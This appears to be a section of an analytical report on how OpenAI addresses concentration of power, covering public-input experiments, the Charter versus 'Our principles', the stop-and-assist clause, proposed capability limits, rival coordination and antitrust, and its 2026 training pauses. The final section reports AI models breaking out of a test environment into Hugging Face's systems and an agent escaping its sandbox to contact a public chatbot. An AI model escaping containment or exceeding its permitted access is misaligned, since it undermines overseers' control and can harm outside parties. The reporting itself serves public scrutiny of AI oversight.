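Altman thinks too much caution about AI can also concentrate power. In an August 2026 podcast he described people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Journalists took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The worry is reasonable, since a rule that let only a few trusted companies run powerful AI would give those companies great power. How much liberty to give up depends on how dangerous the models are, and Altman allows for the trade in "Our principles".

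OpenAI's second reply is competition. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". This supplies what The Decoder found missing in April. Competition helps against a single dominant company, because customers can leave a provider that treats them badly. It helps less against the bad outcome Altman describes in "Our principles", in which a handful of companies hold the power, because those companies can compete hard on price and still share an interest in keeping everyone else out.

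Altman and Pachocki also list public oversight among the things that matter alongside access. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) took up OpenAI's call for democratic processes and explained why individual choice cannot replace them. People can be free to choose among options without having any influence over what the options are. Daly, for example, could decide which stories to read online without knowing why they had appeared in front of her.

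### Experiments with public input

OpenAI's first large attempt to share decisions was a grant program, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams testing democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and "ultimately decide[s] on an outcome" in a transparent way. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish its findings by 20 October 2023, less than five months after the announcement.

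The program covered only model behavior, with questions such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or how it should describe the views of public figures. OpenAI said it chose this scope because it could test modified models against the participants' recommendations. It acknowledged that democratic processes could also address economic impact and the distribution of benefits. The results were not binding, "at least for now", and OpenAI described the work as a complement to government regulation.

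OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports some encouraging results from the program, which nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied to join. One team, Collective Dialogues, used a process designed to find proposals with support across political divides. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

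Other results showed how hard it would be to do this worldwide. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single consultation may not capture what people want. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages because speech recognition tools handled them badly. In Collective Dialogues' sessions, a small group always objected strongly to restricting what assistants may answer, and the majority outvoted them.

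OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the survey, deferred others and rejected the rest.

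This went further than the grants in that it changed the actual rules. But it was not a democratic process by OpenAI's 2023 definition. Participants ranked answers individually and did not deliberate together. They also made none of the decisions. OpenAI's staff chose the prompts, its internal reviewers chose the changes, and nobody asked participants afterward whether the proposals reflected their views. OpenAI disclosed most of these limits and acknowledged that such an automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy".

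OpenAI also wrote that the higher a rule ranked in the Spec, the less likely it was to adopt a change to that rule. That makes sense for safety, since a survey of 1,000 people is a poor reason to drop a ban on helping with weapons. But the rules on mass surveillance and civic participation apply to every deployment, so the public has probably had the least influence over the rules most relevant to the concentration of power.

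OpenAI still names collective alignment as one of the ways it helps "keep humanity in control", but it has not used a similar public process to decide which models to build, when to release them or whether to sell them to an army. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying dangerous technology without people's consent. OpenAI's answer is that gradual release gives society time to learn and respond while the stakes are still low. That is valuable, but it lets the public respond only after OpenAI has made the decision.

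### What OpenAI asks of governments

Elected governments are the most obvious democratic process, and they can bind a company without its consent. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI asks the US Congress for a national framework on the most advanced models. Under this framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have to test the most capable models, help create independent assessors and track progress toward AI that improves itself. OpenAI also supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasize public reporting of risks and incidents, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability for developers.

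Once a comprehensive federal framework exists, OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same safety risks. A single national rule is easier to follow, and Congress is as democratic as a state legislature. But states can act when Congress does not, and under this proposal they could no longer set stricter rules if the federal ones proved weak.

To spread access, the agenda calls for broadband, devices and AI tools for schools and libraries, teacher training, and help for small businesses that want to use AI. To spread wealth, OpenAI says it will work with governments on plans that could include tax reform, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and public wealth funds, which invest on behalf of citizens. Unlike access alone, a public fund with shares in AI companies would give people some of the profits and possibly shareholder votes. OpenAI does not specify how large such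 a fund would be or who would pay into it.

The agenda includes neither rules that would make it easier to switch AI providers nor limits on the size of AI companies, though OpenAI describes the list as not exhaustive. These measures would most directly answer the complaint that access to AI does not give people control over it. The Decoder also asked how democratic processes are supposed to work while AI labs put millions into super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. A company that helps elect legislators has more say over the rules they make than an ordinary voter does.

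The public has more binding control over data centers than it does through surveys, because a data center usually needs permits from local governments, which can often refuse. Altman argues that OpenAI must build enormous amounts of infrastructure to make AI cheap enough for everyone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out the apparent conflict between this expansion and a decentralized future. Daly wants the residents who live with a data center to have a say in it. OpenAI promises a community plan for every site in Stargate, its data center program, and says it will cover its own energy costs.

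### "Our principles" and the Charter

With "Our principles", Altman moved access and public decision-making to the front of OpenAI's stated aims. The two texts compare as follows:

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI benefits all of humanity | The same |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None |
| Concentrated power | Avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | "Resist the potential" of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" |
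| Key decisions | No role for the public | Democratic processes, not AI labs alone |
| Duty to humanity | "Primary fiduciary duty"; minimize conflicts of interest | Neither |
| Other AGI projects | Stop competing with and assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Expect periods of working together on serious problems before proceeding |
| Changing course | No provision | Update positions and be open about when, how and why |

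The new wording on power is broader than the power clause because it is not limited to *uses* of AI and drops the word "unduly". Altman also names control by a few companies as the outcome to avoid and acknowledges that OpenAI is "a much larger force in the world" than it was. But "resist the potential" is vaguer. Under the power clause, a critic can argue that a particular contract enables a use that concentrates power, whereas it is hard to say what would count as OpenAI failing to resist a potential.

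The omissions mostly loosen OpenAI's commitments. Under the Charter, OpenAI owed humanity a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. "Our principles" instead offers openness and invites "an enormous amount of scrutiny". OpenAI wrote that the Charter included feedback from many people inside and outside the company. "Our principles" names only Altman as an author and mentions no consultation, although it promises that AI labs will not make the key decisions alone.

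Altman did not mention the Charter in the new text, but some press accounts treated the text as its replacement. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reported outright that it was a replacement, and Desmarais compared the two as successive versions of one document. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in late June 2026 and introduced it in the present tense as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General also requires the company to publish the Charter.

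The Charter remains in force, but OpenAI now has two sets of principles and has not explained which prevails if they conflict. Its June policy agenda listed the five new principles as the ones that guide its work and left out the Charter. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, welcomed the new text as a standard against which regulators and users could measure OpenAI, but doubted that OpenAI was the best one to enforce it. He pointed to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier and banned the account, but did not alert the police. Altman apologized to the community the day before he published "Our principles". A legislature could decide when AI companies should report users to the police, but in this case OpenAI made the decision alone.

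## Rules for the race between AI companies

Wide access and public decision-making would achieve little if one company or government got so far ahead that it could ignore everyone else. AI could make such a lead unusually hard to close. If two companies improve at the same pace, a six-month lead stays a six-month lead. But once AI does much of the research, the company with the better AI also improves faster, so its lead grows. A company or state with a large enough lead might take over whole industries, break into its rivals' computers or build weapons that nobody could match, and then impose its will on the rest.

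A race also gives each competitor a reason to gather power itself. OpenAI's founders feared in 2017 that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, which gave them a reason to hurry. The rivalry has since spread to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between the two companies for a race-like push toward ever more powerful models.

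### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI anticipated a race to build AGI and committed in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance" that the project would succeed within two years.

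The Charter does not specify who would judge a rival's chances, so OpenAI would presumably have to estimate them itself. It would have poor evidence, because AI companies keep their strongest models and research plans secret. It would also have a strong motive to put the chances just under 50%, so that it could keep competing.

The trigger is awkward to apply when several companies are close together. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a 55% chance of building AGI within two years, and that these chances are independent. The rival meets the condition, but its chance of building AGI first within that time is only about 40%, the same as OpenAI's. If a third company is equally well placed, each has about a 30% chance of being first. Since the clause covers a project that comes close "before we do", OpenAI could argue that neither rival was ahead. Even if it accepted that both qualified,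 it would have to choose which one to help.

Anthropic is the most obvious candidate, and the argument that the clause already applies relies largely on what OpenAI's leaders have said. Altman and Pachocki think AI may be doing much of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which is well under two years away. A rival with similar technology could be on a similar schedule. Altman has publicly agreed with Amodei about the need to slow the pace of AI development, so he would struggle to argue that Anthropic does not care about safety. A critic could at least ask OpenAI to publish its estimate and explain why the clause does not apply.

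There are good arguments on the other side. An AI that does a large share of AI research might still fall short of the Charter's definition of AGI, which covers far more kinds of work. A rival can be close to AGI without being ahead of OpenAI. People can also disagree about what counts as "value-aligned", since a company can take safety seriously and still want to restrict AI more than OpenAI thinks is good for people's freedom. OpenAI offered the two-year condition only as an example of what "might" be typical.

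Applying the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a leading project and assist it could also break the promise to avoid unduly concentrating power. If OpenAI gave its researchers and computing power to that project, developers would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, but the leader would also have one fewer competitor to restrain it. The Charter has no rule for choosing between these aims.

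OpenAI can reasonably say that the clause, as worded, does not yet apply. But it could say the same in almost any situation short of a rival announcing AGI, so the clause constrains OpenAI very little. Altman left the clause out of "Our principles", and it is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation.

### The 2023 proposals

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI treated concentrated power as a danger comparable to losing control of AI. It warned that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims conflict with people's) could do grievous harm, and added that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". OpenAI did not discuss what a company with the same lead might do, though it supported "great scrutiny" of everyone trying to build AGI.

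It also suggested that AGI projects coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It proposed public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and that major governments have insight into the largest runs.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever developed these ideas three months later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted the leading projects to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit the yearly growth in AI capability. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether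 developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules the agency was likely to set, and individual countries could then enforce them.

"Governance of superintelligence" proposes sparing less capable models from licenses and audits, which would protect smaller companies and open-source developers. It says that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail, partly because the cost of building it falls every year. Falling costs also complicate the proposed inspections, because tracking computing power and energy works while dangerous systems need enormous data centers but gets harder as the same capability fits into smaller ones.

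The proposal was also better suited to preventing accidents than to preventing domination. It called for the international authority to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A company could pass every safety inspection and still be far ahead of everyone else. An annual growth limit would not necessarily help, because a company that is a year ahead stays ahead if everyone improves at the same maximum rate. The joint government project would end the race between its members, but whoever ran it would control the most powerful AI in the world.

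### Altman's statements from August to October 2026

In his August 2026 podcast interview, Altman warned that fear of losing control of AI could itself lead people to concentrate power (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). The warning also applies to his own 2023 proposal for an authority that can restrict the deployment of AI everywhere. Such an authority would be extremely powerful, and people who accepted it out of fear might later be unable to remove it.

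On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Altman then replied at length in the essay where he named his two great dangers, loss of control and concentrated power. According to Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wrote that avoiding both meant "walking a narrow middle path", on which no single country or lab gains outsized power. The path is narrow because the remedies conflict. Governments can watch a few AI developers more easily than hundreds, but with hundreds it is harder for any one to dominate.

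According to Altman, before a major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the run is safe enough to begin. This matters because older safety rules focused on the release of finished models, and a company could gain a large lead from a model it never released. Altman also welcomed independent auditors. He distinguished pacing from stopping, but accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI could, and wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

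Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements, and rules for reporting incidents. It also argued that the United States should lead. This is in slight tension with Altman's warning about any single country controlling everyone's AI, although a country can lead on standards without having that control.

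In October Altman reportedly described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese article, relays this account from The Information, which relied on two people familiar with the meeting. OpenAI did not publish the remarks as official strategy.

| Route | How it would work | Altman's reported view |
|---|---|---|
| International agency | Companies keep developing AI, but a body like the IAEA inspects and restrains the most capable models | Preferred |
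| Merger of labs | The main labs merge, or do their most advanced work through one institution that supplies models to member countries | Possible, but needs coordination on a large scale |
| One dominant company | A company whose AI can improve itself becomes strong enough to deny its rivals computing power | Very bad |

Altman named the merger plan after Hassabis and the dominant-company plan after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. 虎嗅网 points out that neither label is quite fair. In July Hassabis had proposed a standards body to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Yudkowsky had used destroying the world's AI chips as an example of how drastic an act it would take to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and had said he did not recommend it.

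Altman's rejection of a dominant company fits his public statements. But he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind competitors such as Anthropic while it waited for governments and companies to coordinate. He wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which route to promote.

His reasoning is understandable, because a company that drops out of the race loses influence over the rules and may leave the lead to someone less careful. But every other company can reason the same way, and then nobody slows down. OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist clause for this situation, and promised in it to be the company that stops competing.

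### The proposed limits on superintelligence

That month, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would "soon" publish concrete proposals for pacing. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

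They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

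OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives each a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2. More generally, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words. In practice, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.

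A shared number would make it easier to compare companies, provided they all tested their models on the same text and in the same way. But it's hard to use a perplexity score to compare a model with people, who rarely work by predicting the next word. Perplexity also doesn't measure what tools a model can use or how many copies its owner can run. If two companies had equally capable models but one could run a thousand times as many copies, that company would be much more powerful. So the proposed limit would restrict how smart each model is, but not how much AI one company controls.

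A ceiling on capability could still help to spread power in a way that the 2023 growth limit would not. If the leading company has to wait at a threshold, others can catch up, though how far depends on what developers must do to pass it. If they need expensive safety research to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, the richest companies will probably pass first and pull ahead again.

The plan's larger weakness is that it lacks the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is vaguer here than the one from 2023, which at least described an inspector and its powers. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy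 way of saying "there are no limits".

Downes is right about the present, since no company has to do anything differently until somebody sets a threshold. But he is too dismissive of the principle that companies must demonstrate safeguards before going further. If companies accepted it, the burden of proof would move from the people who want to stop a project to those who want to continue it. That would be a significant change, and OpenAI could begin by setting a threshold for itself.

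### Agreements between rivals

OpenAI argues that AI companies need shared rules because otherwise the careful ones fall behind. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, OpenAI had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, as its policy chief Chris Lehane said. The three companies reportedly hope to launch an American standards body around the end of 2026. It would help independent evaluators examine safety practices inside AI companies and set up a system for reporting incidents. The three companies have disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others.

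An agreement like this could slow a dangerous race, but the companies with the most to lose from new competitors would write the rules. If a safety assessment cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have worried that heavy regulation would strengthen the companies already in front, as 虎嗅网 reports. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but they may still be right. Exempting less capable models, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, would protect small developers only until they came close to the frontier and started to threaten the leaders.

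Cooperation also carries a legal risk. On 18 September four paying AI subscribers, who want to represent others across the country, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would give customers less for their money. Huamani reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay and his rivals replied. The plaintiffs say it began with a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

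American antitrust law generally allows competitors to make similar decisions independently, but restricts agreements between them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to private companies choosing "collective restraint" over individual responsibility. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. The suit faces an obvious difficulty, because executives who endorse each other's essays have not necessarily agreed to anything. A formal agreement to stop at the same perplexity threshold would give such plaintiffs a much stronger case.

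Amodei had anticipated the problem and wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or a new law before starting to earn the public's confidence. His position makes sense for safety cases, audits and other measures that OpenAI can adopt alone, but it is less convincing for shared limits on capability, which only work if rivals accept them too. The stop-and-assist clause could also conflict with antitrust law, because OpenAI would be agreeing with a competitor to stop competing.

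Legislation would largely avoid this difficulty and give people outside the industry a say. It could also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But a law in one country does not slow developers in another, and Altman thought OpenAI most clearly needed government support on international matters.

### The training pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause. Its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model showed early signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

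The security improvements that followed were not enough. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to be searching for information got out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its latest models, the second such pause in three months, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It decided not to restart the training run involved and said more pauses might follow. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also covers the decision.

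Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That claim is believable, since OpenAI gave up research time while its rivals were free to continue. The pause is also better evidence than another statement of principle, because OpenAI acted first, without assurance that anyone would follow.

The pause is limited evidence for several reasons. OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its developer services running, so it did not give up existing sales. By 23 October, about four weeks after announcing the pause, it was resuming frontier training with stronger defenses, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Anthropic also had security incidents that summer. It responded by pausing non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, which may have reduced the ground OpenAI lost. OpenAI also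 had selfish reasons to pause, because another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits or new regulation.

The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of some weeks when its own systems have visibly failed, but weak evidence that it would let a rival reach AGI first. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, and by the time training was restarting, Altman had reportedly told his staff that the company must not fall behind.
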